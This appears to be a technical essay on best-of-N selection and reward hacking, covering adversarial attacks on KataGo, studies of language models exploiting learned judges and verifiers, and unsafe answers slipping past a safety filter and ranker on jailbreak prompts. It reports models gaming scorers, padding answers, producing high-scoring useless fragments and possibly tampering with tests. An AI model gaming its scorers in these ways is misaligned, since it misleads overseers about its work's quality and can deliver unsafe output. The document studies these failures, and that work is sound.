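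According to KataGo's training site, the main training run was still going in spring 2026, and a new strongest network was uploaded that March. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix blind spots continued through 2025, but Go networks in general remain weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races. Around August 2026, KataGo released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, an online Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*.

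None of these three pages includes a test against an adversary newly trained to beat the current networks, the kind of test that the earlier defences failed. The switch to transformers does not show that the weakness is gone, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer had it too.

### Search that reaches real outcomes

More search made KataGo harder to beat even though its evaluation had a serious, repeatable flaw, so the Go results do not show that a larger search budget makes an exploitable program worse. Search failed to remove the flaw because it depended on the same network. The value head misjudged the ring in each new position, and the policy head, which selects which moves to search, tended to miss the danger too. The search had to rely on that selection because, at 250 moves per position, even a billion visits would not cover every four-move sequence, and the traps took about eight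 moves to play out.

Considering the opponent's best reply protects a program only if the program recognizes that reply, and KataGo's network rated the encirclement as harmless. Averaging the results of the search's visits makes the problem worse. Suppose one visit in a hundred below a move reaches the capture and returns 0, while the rest return the network's mistaken 0.99. The average is still 0.98. The search sends more visits to the capture on the opponent's turns only after it has found it.

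A good objection to applying these findings to language models is that best-of-N never replaces the scorer's estimate with a true result. KataGo's search does replace its network's estimate when a line of play reaches the end of the game, because the rules then determine the result. With unlimited search, every line would end this way and the network's errors would not matter. In best-of-N, the same scorer rates every extra sample, so we can't learn an output's true quality by increasing N.

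The objection is right that looking further ahead in Go can lead to better information, whereas drawing another sample does not make the scorer more accurate about any of the samples. The attacks on KataGo fit this difference. The passing trick failed once KataGo had 32 visits, probably because the real result was only two passes away. The gift attack, which depends on an error two or three moves deep, also became less effective with more search. The cyclic attack takes longer to play out, and it still won most games at ten million visits. Even there, search does not have to reach the end of the game, because the network's evaluation corrects itself shortly before the capture. These attacks targeted different versions of KataGo, so the pattern is only suggestive.

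KataGo's improvement with more search is therefore no reason to expect best-of-N to improve with more samples, which can make an exploit more likely to be selected. Search's failure to remove KataGo's weakness is more likely to carry over, though this is an inference. KataGo still chose losing moves after a billion visits, even though its search could reach real game outcomes, so a method that relies only on a fixed score has even less chance of correcting a systematic error.

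For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a finished game is a reliable check, such as a test suite. A search using such checks could improve with a larger budget, as KataGo did, provided the checks cover everything the designer wants. It would not protect against harm that the checks don't measure.

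## A generator that has learned what the scorer rewards

The adversary that beat KataGo found its method by playing about a million games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Training a language model on a fixed scorer's ratings is similar, even though the developers want good answers, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that exploit the scorer's mistakes. If the same scorer then ranks the model's outputs, best-of-N chooses among candidates already fitted to those mistakes.

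### How a generator comes to favour exploits

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. An exploit can spread this way only if the model happens to write it and the scorer accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply the rate at which the model writes an exploit by the rate at which the scorer accepts it, and call the product exposure. If 2 per cent of a model's answers are just an opening brace, and the scorer accepts that as correct on 60 per cent of problems, a training step with 256 answers rewards the exploit about three times.

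Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only reward source, and tracked 14 known tricks. The original model used the tricks only 19 times in 174,760 answers, too rarely for any to spread, so the researchers first added them through a short round of fine-tuning. A trick then took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The trick the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of those runs, and the one the model used most often did so in only two.

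None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer is reinforced seven times as strongly as each accepted answer would be if the judge accepted seven. On a hard problem, the exploit is often the only answer the judge accepts. Designers also have the most reason to raise N on hard problems.

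A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how safe it was to use as a reward. Of two related judges, one was 98 per cent accurate and the other 93 per cent. The more accurate judge accepted an answer consisting of a single brace on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the other. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

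Exploits can also enter through training data. Developers often draw many solutions, keep those a verifier accepts, and train the model on them. Let p be the chance that the generator solves a problem and f the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong solution. If the verifier accepts every correct solution, then by the formula in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

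$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

If the verifier accepts 5 per cent of wrong solutions (f = 0.05), about 5 per cent of accepted solutions are wrong for a problem the generator solves half the time, but 83 per cent are wrong for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. The chance of getting at least one accepted solution to the harder problem rises from 22 per cent with four samples to 98 per cent with 64. Drawing more samples therefore adds more hard problems to the training data, mostly with wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

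A generator's behaviour can shift towards what the scorer rewards without any change to its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that automatically revised its own prompt. One revision adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23 to 80 per cent. The system became no more precise at finding defects, which was its task.

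A capable model can also exploit a scorer on purpose. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One model wrote a scoring rubric for each question, and a second model read it and tried to get the highest score regardless of honesty. One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric gave full credit for "0.0%". The second model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that no figure could be derived scored 36.

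Across 150 such questions, the attacker beat between 8 and 26 per cent of rubrics, depending on which model had written them. These rates are uncertain because a third model labelled answers as dishonest or not. On 45 harder questions, replacing only that model changed the attacker's success rate from 33 to 76 per cent. The attacker was also following instructions, so the study measures what a model can do when it sees the rubric, not how often it would do so without being told to.

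A model instructed to fool a judge can fail to do so. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) asked a model to write subtly wrong code that a judge would overrate. Most of the code was correct, and the judge rated it 0.21 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. The most overrated of 32 ordinary samples scored 0.53 too high on average, and Reddy and Karmakar conclude that selection was the greater danger. However, they identified the overrated samples by comparing the judge's ratings with real test results, which best-of-N cannot do. The 0.53 figure therefore shows how bad an exploit selection could return, but not how often it would return one.

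### What a larger share of exploits does to best-of-N

If a share s of a generator's outputs are exploits that outrank everything else, best-of-N returns one whenever at least one appears among the N draws. The probability is

$$1-(1-s)^N.$$

The table combines this with the earlier model of a scorer that is wrong only about its highest-rated outputs. In that model, true quality equals the score for scores up to 1 − s and is 0 for higher scores.

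| Exploit share s | Best N | Expected quality at best N | Chance of an exploit at N = 16 | Expected quality at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.94 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 2% | 7 | 0.74 | 28% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.62 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.34 | 97% | 0.02 |

Suppose a designer sets N to 16 when 0.1 per cent of outputs are exploits. This is sensible, since expected quality is within about 0.01 of its peak. If further training then raises the share of exploits to 20 per cent, the same setting returns an exploit almost every time. Lowering N to 2 recovers only about a third of the lost quality, and the result is barely better than a single random answer, which has an expected quality of 0.32.

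This can happen even if the exploits have some value and don't outrank every good output. Wahi tests two scorers on a generator with five possible outputs. One scorer overrates two outputs that together make up 4 per cent of what the generator writes. Expected quality rises from 0.31 with one draw to 0.68 with eight, then falls towards 0.10 with more draws. The other scorer overrates an output that the generator writes half the time, and expected quality drops to 0.18 with only two draws. Wahi varied the scorer and kept the generator the same, but a generator that learned to write the overrated outputs more often would move from the first pattern towards immediate decline.

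The training experiments in this section measure the generator's own outputs and do not apply best-of-N to the trained model afterwards. They therefore do not directly show that a hacked generator makes selection worse, though the inference is a short one. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the known tricks appeared in about 0.01 per cent of answers at the start, so 16 draws from the original model would have included one at most 0.2 per cent of the time. In runs where a trick spread, it could eventually fill most of each group of eight answers, which would leave best-of-N with the same judge little else to choose from.

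### Average and worst-case false acceptance

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) treats the problem as a game in which the designer first fixes a pass-or-fail scorer and the generator then responds. Let t be the chance that a correct answer passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. By Bayes' rule, passing multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. In an earlier example, a generator was right 30 per cent of the time, and the scorer passed 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The multiplier is therefore 9, and passing raises the odds from 3:7 to 27:7. This is a 79 per cent chance of being correct, the level at which best-of-N stopped improving.

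In general, if p is the share of correct answers and q = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that an answer passes, then Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of returning a correct answer as

$$\frac{pt}{q}\left(1-(1-q)^N\right).$$

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction in front does not depend on N, so the whole expression approaches that fraction.

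The rate f is an average over the wrong answers that a generator ordinarily writes. A generator trained to pass will favour the wrong answers most likely to be accepted, so Aksu replaces f with a worst-case rate, the highest that any generator of wrong answers could achieve. If that rate is 90 per cent in the example, the multiplier falls to 1. Best-of-N is then right 30 per cent of the time, the same as a single draw, even though the scorer still rejects 90 per cent of ordinary wrong answers.

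If a scorer always gives the same verdict on the same text, a generator can pass every time on a prompt by repeating one wrong answer that the scorer accepts. The worst-case false acceptance rate for that prompt is then 100 per cent, and accepted answers in the example would be right 28 per cent of the time, slightly less often than random ones. Few learned scorers could avoid this on every prompt. But a real generator has to find such an answer first, and training reinforces only answers the model already writes occasionally. In practice, the false acceptance rate should start near the average and move towards the worst case as training continues.

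When a scorer ranks outputs, the limit depends on the very highest-scoring ones. If a generator fills the top of the score range with exploits, the limit falls, even if the scorer ranks most other pairs correctly.

### Attacks on frozen and corrected scorers

Reddy and Karmakar built a small test in which they could measure true quality exactly. The task was to reproduce a hidden program of four simple operations, such as adding 1 or doubling. A candidate program's true quality was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. A learned scorer estimated this from superficial features: which operations occurred, which pairs were adjacent, and the program's length. The attack was a 250-step search that, at each step, proposed 16 small changes to the current program and moved to the highest-scoring result.

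| Scorer under attack | True quality at the end | Score minus true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the program | 0.87 | 0 |
| Learned, frozen | 0.18 | +0.04 |
| Learned, regularly corrected | 0.30 | −0.10 |

After every 25 steps, they ran 25 of the programs the search had visited and retrained the scorer on the results to correct it. With the frozen scorer, the search got stuck after about 15 steps but still did better than a random program, whose true quality averaged 0.08. Plain best-of-N with the frozen scorer did worse, peaking near N = 512 and falling to 0.10 at N = 2,048, possibly because the step-by-step search settled on a moderately overrated program nearby, while thousands of random draws could reach the most overrated programs anywhere.

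They repeated the attack with about ten billion possible programs and three search methods, one of which deliberately moved away from regions that the scorer had just learned to rate correctly. The frozen scorer overrated the resulting programs by 0.26 to 0.28, and the corrected one by at most 0.04. True quality improved much less, from 0.21 without correction to 0.28 with it when the search avoided corrected regions. Searches guided by real test results reached 0.59 to 0.68, so the corrected scorer still could not recognize the best programs.

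A third experiment used real reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on short Python exercises, under four kinds of reward. The two corrected runs retrained the scorer every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent outputs.

| Reward during training | Score at the end | Peak true quality | True quality at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scorer | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
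| Scorer corrected with a language model's ratings | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Scorer corrected with test results | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Test results | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

By the end of training under the frozen scorer, the model was writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long, which received the highest scores in the table. The 90 per cent fall from peak performance that Reddy and Karmakar emphasize overstates the scorer's effect, because the run rewarded with real test results also finished a third below its own peak. The gap between the two runs at the end of training, 0.06 with the frozen scorer and 0.46 with real test results, is a better measure, though each figure comes from a single run.

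Correction works best when someone finds the scorer's mistakes early. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train two language models to look for them. One writes a response, and the other writes an alternative chosen to make a group of preference models disagree about which is better. People can then label the disputed pairs. The method can miss a mistake that all the preference models share. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead uses correctness labels for a sample of responses to adjust the training updates. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced hacking and increased correctness.

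Blocking an exploit sometimes solves the problem, but sometimes the generator learns another. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put long strings of code into its actions, which overwhelmed a language-model judge and made it accept failures. Adding a style check stopped this. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule to block one trick. A different trick replaced it each time, and they had correctly predicted which one in three of the runs.

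### What an audit can predict

A designer would prefer to know before training whether a generator is likely to exploit a scorer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task where the quality of an answer can be measured exactly. The model had to name the features that decided whether an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute which features mattered in each case.

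They then built scorers with deliberate defects and measured each one's selection error, which is the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting half. Finally, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each scorer for 150 steps, starting from a true quality of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Scorer | Selection error before training | True quality after training |
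|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Rewards naming the deciding features, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rewards any set of features sufficient for the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Two of these scorers did not penalize irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with both. One late example named eight features when only three mattered. The scorer that rewarded any sufficient set of features gave the trained model 0.94, although the model's true quality had fallen to 0.667.

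The scorer that checked only the decision had by far the highest selection error but did less damage. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. A ranking error does the most harm when it favours an exploit the generator can produce. For the same amount of ranking error that reached training, scorers that overrated answers on average did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them.

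When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software, hardware and models, overrating was again more harmful, but the amount of harm changed considerably. The scorer that rewarded any sufficient set lowered true quality by 0.22 in the original runs and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in the new ones. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. An audit of this kind can therefore identify a dangerous scorer but cannot yet predict how far true quality will fall during training.

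A more accurate scorer reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a scorer that agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time with one that agreed 92 per cent. Training against the better scorer led to less hacking, but throughout training that scorer still credited the model with newly meeting some criteria that the panel judged it had not met.

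### Three ways for selection to fail

When best-of-N returns a bad answer, an exploit may have beaten a good answer, or there may have been no good answer to choose. Qin and colleagues removed the attacker and tested ordinary selection on 18 of their hardest questions. A model that had never seen the rubric wrote five answers to each question, and a judge used the rubric to choose one. For five questions, none of the answers was honest, so no selection rule could have succeeded. For the other 13, the judge always chose an honest answer.

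Selection returned a dishonest answer 28 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice among the five. It picked an honest answer on all 13 questions that had one, whereas a random choice would have been dishonest on those questions about 23 per cent of the time. On the full set of 45 hard questions, the instructed attacker had beaten at least 36 per cent of the rubrics from every model tested. A rubric that is easy to exploit can still be useful when the generator isn't trying to exploit it. The sample is small, though, and the true failure rate on questions with an honest answer could be as high as about 20 per cent.

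A designer looking at bad results needs to know which of three failures has occurred, because more samples affect each one differently.

| Failure | Effect of raising N | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits outrank good outputs | Makes it worse | A better scorer, or a smaller N |
| No good output is present | Helps if the generator can produce one | A better generator |
| All the samples share one flaw | Very little | A different generator or prompt |

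Even without hacking, a set of outputs often contains no good one. Iyengar reports that one model solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model would have helped less than expected, since the two tended to fail on the same problems.

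Shared flaws also change the exploit calculation, which applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose 20 per cent of a generator's outputs overall are exploits. If the share is 20 per cent on every prompt, best-of-16 returns an exploit 97 per cent of the time. If the generator always exploits the scorer on one prompt in five and never on the others, best-of-N returns an exploit on 20 per cent of prompts, whatever N is. In that case, drawing more samples neither adds exploits nor helps on the affected prompts. A generator that deliberately reasons its way to the same exploit in every sample would fit this pattern.

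For majority votes, Aksu gives a formula for how much such sharing matters. If any two votes have a correlation of γ, then n votes are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. The formula does not apply directly to best-of-N, which returns one output and takes no vote, but it does apply to a panel of judges that votes on whether to accept an answer. Judges share mistakes too. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

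Training a generator against a frozen scorer can cause all three failures at once. Exploits become more common, good outputs become rarer, and the outputs can become more alike, as with the short fragments in Reddy and Karmakar's experiment.

### When a checker is sound

A sound checker has a worst-case false acceptance rate of zero, so a generator can pass it only by being right. Optimizing against such a checker therefore produces better answers, even though the same pressure produces exploits against a learned scorer. In Reddy and Karmakar's small test, the same search reached 0.18 against the frozen scorer and 0.87 when the scorer ran the programs.

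Such checkers exist where formal rules determine whether an output is valid. Aksu's examples are proof checkers and the type systems of programming languages, which reject certain kinds of invalid program. Reddy and Karmakar add program execution and the rules of games. But a checker is sound only for the property it checks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model should infer a general rule, such as "trains with red cars go east". Their verifier only checked whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained against it learned to list each train's direction instead of finding the rule, and a stricter check removed this shortcut.

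Test suites for code have a similar gap, because a wrong program may pass all the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that with imperfect tests, the best number of attempts was three or fewer, even if computation were free. If returning a wrong program does ten times as much harm as returning a right one does good, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model tested. Running the tests also requires a secure environment. Reddy and Karmakar saw no attacks on their environment, but they warn that a more capable model might tamper with the tests or with the system that runs them.

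However, no program can prove that medical advice is wise, or that an answer to a suspicious question will not help someone cause harm. For safety in particular, designers generally rely on learned classifiers, and a hostile user can search for prompts whose harmful answers those classifiers accept.

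## A safety filter followed by a ranker, tested on hostile prompts

Designers often handle hostile prompts by filtering outputs with a safety classifier and then ranking those that pass with a reward model. Any unsafe output that passes the filter competes with the safe ones on reward. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the system returns such an unsafe output. They do not count cases where no output passes and the system abstains.

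Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions, and the filter accepts any output with a safety score of at least 0.95, a number invented for this example.

| Draw | Answer | Safety score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short refusal | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| 2 | Refusal with an offer of legitimate help | 0.99 | 4.0 |
| 3 | Dangerous instructions | 0.10 | not ranked |
| 4 | Dangerous instructions in a neutral, technical tone | 0.96 | 6.3 |

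The system returns the polite refusal with three draws but dangerous instructions with four, because the filter wrongly accepted the last answer and the ranker placed it above both refusals. Wachi and colleagues call the first error contamination, meaning that some of the outputs that pass the filter are unsafe. They call the second amplification, meaning that the ranker tends to select unsafe outputs more often than a random choice among the passing outputs would.

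The generator need not have learned to exploit either scorer, since a hostile prompt already makes harmful outputs more common.

### How the risk grows with the number of samples

Choose any reward level t. Let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let b be the same probability for an unsafe output. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking with N draws is at least

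$$(1-a)^N-(1-a-b)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that no safe passing output scores above t. The second is the chance that no passing output, safe or unsafe, scores above t. Their difference is the chance that at least one unsafe passing output scores above t while no safe one does. When that happens, the ranker must select an unsafe output. The bound holds for every t, so we can use the t that gives the highest value. Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe outputs gives an upper bound on the risk.

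In the simplest case, 1 per cent of the generator's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outrank every safe output. If t is the highest reward of any safe output, then a = 0 and b = 0.01, so the bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N.

| N | Chance of an unsafe selection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 256 | 92% |
| 500 | 99% |

This is the same formula as for a generator with a fixed share of exploits. The filter doesn't change the formula, because these outputs pass by assumption. A stricter filter helps only if it removes some of this 1 per cent. If it rejects half of the safe outputs instead, every figure in the table stays the same.

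The other 99 per cent of outputs might also be unsafe, with the filter correctly rejecting all of them. With one draw, the system then abstains 99 per cent of the time. With 100 draws, it returns an unsafe answer 63 per cent of the time, because each extra draw gives the filter another chance to let an unsafe output through. The ranker can't prevent this, since it never has a safe output to choose. A designer who measures safety only on the prompts that received an answer would miss the increase, because 100 per cent of those answers are unsafe at any N.

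### The condition on the highest rewards

As N grows, the outcome depends on which kind of passing output is more common at very high rewards. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if there is a reward level that safe outputs almost never exceed in N draws but unsafe outputs almost always do. The level may rise with N. If a_N and b_N are the two probabilities at the level chosen for N draws, the condition is

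$$N a_N \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N b_N \to \infty.$$

Here N a_N is the expected number of safe passing outputs above the level, and N b_N is the expected number of unsafe ones. If the ranker's errors are normally distributed and true quality is bounded, the condition holds whenever the errors vary more for unsafe passing outputs than for safe ones, however rare the unsafe outputs are.

However, reaching the limit may take far more draws than is practical. Suppose safe outputs have an average reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and unsafe outputs average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The unsafe spread is wider, so the condition holds. But by the crossover formula of Yano and colleagues, it would take about 10³¹ draws for the highest unsafe reward to match the highest safe one, even if both kinds of output were equally common. A designer therefore needs to know how much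 wider the unsafe spread is.

Safety hacking can also occur when average error is low. Wachi and colleagues show this with a generator that has two possible outputs, an unsafe one with probability ε and a safe one otherwise. The filter scores the unsafe output exactly at the passing threshold, and the ranker gives it a slightly higher reward than the safe one. The filter's root-mean-square error, a measure of its typical error, is then the threshold times √ε. With a threshold of 0.95 and ε at one in ten thousand, this is less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet with about 30,000 draws, the chance of selecting the unsafe output is 95 per cent. The ranker's error can be as small as we like, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards.

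A better filter still lowers the risk for a fixed number of draws. In this example, 16 draws lead to an unsafe selection 15 per cent of the time if ε is 1 per cent, but 0.16 per cent of the time if ε is 0.01 per cent. A filter that wrongly accepts a tenth as many outputs allows roughly ten times as many draws at the same risk.

Prompts also differ in risk. Wachi and colleagues show that the overall rate of safety hacking eventually reaches at least the share of prompts that meet the condition on high rewards. An average rate of 15 per cent could therefore mean a moderate risk on every prompt, or near-certain failure on about one prompt in seven.

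### A toy experiment

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation. Each draw had a 39 per cent chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60 per cent chance of being rejected. Among the outputs that passed, true quality was 0.8 for safe ones and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The ranker's scores were these values plus random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe outputs and 1.0 for unsafe ones. It therefore usually rated an unsafe output lower than a safe one, but occasionally rated an unsafe output far higher.

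With one draw, 2.3 per cent of returned outputs were unsafe, close to the 2.5 per cent expected from the set-up. With 8,192 draws, 99.96 per cent were unsafe, and average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the system instead chose at random among the outputs that passed the filter, the unsafe share stayed near its starting level.

The same set-up implies a rate of about 14 per cent at N = 100 and 69 per cent at N = 1,000. The theorem's best bounds put the rate at N = 1,000 between about 57 and 76 per cent.

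The next table shows what happened at 8,192 draws when Wachi and colleagues changed only the spread of the ranker's errors on unsafe outputs.

| Standard deviation of errors on unsafe outputs | Unsafe selections |
|---|---|
| 0.2, the same as for safe outputs | 0% |
| 0.6 | 69.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.96% |
| 1.2 | 99.98% |

The filter let through the same 1 per cent of outputs in every row. With equal spreads, the unsafe rate fell to zero by N = 32, so drawing more samples made the system safer. Contamination alone therefore does not determine whether drawing more samples is harmful. But the researchers chose the fivefold difference in spread themselves, so the simulation does not show how real rankers behave.

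### Two rankers on the same hostile prompts

For the language-model experiment, Wachi and colleagues took harmful requests from three public collections, *JailbreakBench* (2024), *HarmBench* (2024) and AdvBench. After removing duplicates, they had 714 prompts for testing and 179 for choosing settings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, wrote 256 responses to each prompt.

The filter was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Its model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, reports better results than GPT-4 on the developers' internal safety tests. A response passed only if the filter gave it at least a 95 per cent probability of being safe. About 83 per cent of responses to the 179 extra prompts passed. A reward model called Beaver ranked the responses that passed.

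The researchers used the HarmBench classifier, which neither the filter nor the ranker used, to judge whether the selected response was actually unsafe. To estimate results for smaller budgets, they shuffled each prompt's 256 responses 100 times and averaged the results. They then repeated the selection with another ranker, Skywork-Reward-V2, using the same responses, filter decisions and safety labels.

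| Share of answered prompts | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe selection, N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe selection, N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe candidate left, N = 256 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe candidate outranked safe ones, N = 256 | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Increasing the budget from 1 to 256 raised the rate of unsafe selections by about half with Beaver and lowered it by a quarter with Skywork. The last two rows split the rate at N = 256 into its two possible causes, and their sums differ slightly from the totals because of rounding.

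With one draw, an unsafe response can be selected only if no safe candidate is available. With 256 draws, at least one safe response almost always passes the filter, so unsafe selections for this reason fall from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent of prompts. A ranker that always ranked safe responses first would have had no other unsafe selections. Beaver ranked an unsafe response first on a further 11.7 per cent of prompts, although a safe one was available.

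This second part would grow with N even if the ranker ordered responses at random, because safe and unsafe candidates would more often both be present. Its growth alone therefore does not prove that Beaver favours unsafe responses. For any one prompt, a random ranker's total rate of unsafe selections among answered attempts would not change with N. If its overall rate also stayed at 9.1 per cent, about 7.5 points would come from outranking safe candidates at N = 256, compared with 11.7 for Beaver and 5.3 for Skywork.

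Swapping the rankers provides the clearer evidence. Both rankers selected from the same filtered responses, and the same prompts had no safe candidate in either case. The 6.6-point gap between their totals can therefore come only from how they ordered the responses.

The experiment also measured overall quality by having the language model gpt-5-mini rate the selected responses, with low marks for unsafe or useless answers. With Beaver, this rating fell as N grew, while Beaver's own reward kept rising. Because the rating combines safety and usefulness, its fall is weaker evidence about safety than the HarmBench labels are.

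### A different filter, and fewer abstentions

Wachi and colleagues also replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, a smaller safety classifier, and set its threshold so that it passed about the same share of responses. With Beaver as the ranker, unsafe selections rose from 12.1 per cent at N = 1 to 14.8 per cent at N = 256. Cases with no safe candidate again fell, to 1.0 per cent, while cases where an unsafe response outranked a safe one rose from zero to 13.8 per cent. The standard errors for the overall rates were 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the overall increase is less certain than this shift.

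These rates exclude prompts on which the system abstained. Abstentions fell from 14.2 per cent of prompts at N = 1 to 1.3 per cent at N = 256, because with more draws at least one output is more likely to pass the filter. As a share of all hostile prompts, unsafe answers therefore rose from roughly 10 to 15 per cent, a steeper rise than in the published rates. Abstaining is a safe response to a harmful request, and increasing N makes it rarer whichever ranker the designer uses.

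When both safe and unsafe responses passed ShieldGemma at N = 256, an unsafe one had the highest reward 35 per cent of the time. Together with the 13.8 per cent for outranking, this implies that both kinds passed on about 39 per cent of answered prompts. On most of the others, no unsafe response passed in 256 draws, so no ranker could have chosen one. This helps explain why the increase is much smaller than in the toy experiment, where every prompt had the same 1 per cent of unsafe passing outputs.

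### Why the rankers disagreed

The way Beaver was trained to rate answers probably explains its results, although Wachi and colleagues did not test this. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a thorough answer to a question about becoming a serial killer wins on helpfulness, and a refusal wins on harmlessness. They trained the reward model only on the helpfulness comparisons and trained a separate cost model on harm. In the model card, *Beaver's Reward Model*, the developers at PKU-Alignment likewise describe the reward model's purpose as making a model more helpful.

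A system that uses this ranker leaves safety entirely to the filter. If a harmful answer gets through, it can receive a high reward for its detail, while a safe refusal receives a low one. Dai and colleagues intended the reward model to be used with the cost model, which penalized harm during training.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the preference data behind Beaver-style rewards, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and whether an answer was safe. But a correlation mostly reflects typical answers, while best-of-256 depends on the highest-scoring ones. Among responses that passed the filter in the experiment, Beaver gave very high rewards to a larger share of the unsafe ones than of the safe ones; Skywork did the opposite.

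In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Skywork on a wider range of preferences, using 26 million pairs of answers selected with both human and automated checks. The version used as a ranker scored 96.7 on the safety part of RewardBench v2, a test of reward models. On another test, it identified the more harmless answer 82.8 per cent of the time. Such a ranker can act as a second safety check because it tends to give lower scores to some of the unsafe responses that the filter missed.

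These scores do not guarantee safe selection. Skywork still ranked an unsafe response above a safe one on 5.3 per cent of prompts, and a larger N might produce unsafe responses that score even higher. Liu and colleagues warn that a better score on one benchmark often does not carry over to others. To predict the effect of a larger N, a designer would need to compare the highest rewards among safe and unsafe responses that pass the filter in use.

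The ranking score can also include safety directly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* subtracts a learned safety cost from the reward. It uses a small sample of prompts to set the weight of this cost so that the expected cost stays within a limit. An unsafe response that barely passed a filter could then rank below a refusal. But a response that the cost model wrongly rates as safe would keep its full reward, and a limit on the average cost still allows some unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues instead propose a selection rule that limits amplification but cannot remove contamination.

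### How reliable are the safety labels?

The main weakness of the language-model experiment is that it had to use another classifier as a proxy for true safety. *HarmBench* describes how its developers made this classifier by training a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4's judgements, repeatedly adding cases on which the two disagreed. The classifier is therefore also a learned scorer and makes errors of its own.

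How often it agrees with people depends on the responses. *JailbreakBench* reports 78 per cent agreement on its sample, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 82 and 90 per cent in two settings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much less favourable, but it collected its 6,642 human labels only for responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. People considered 1,437 of these harmful.

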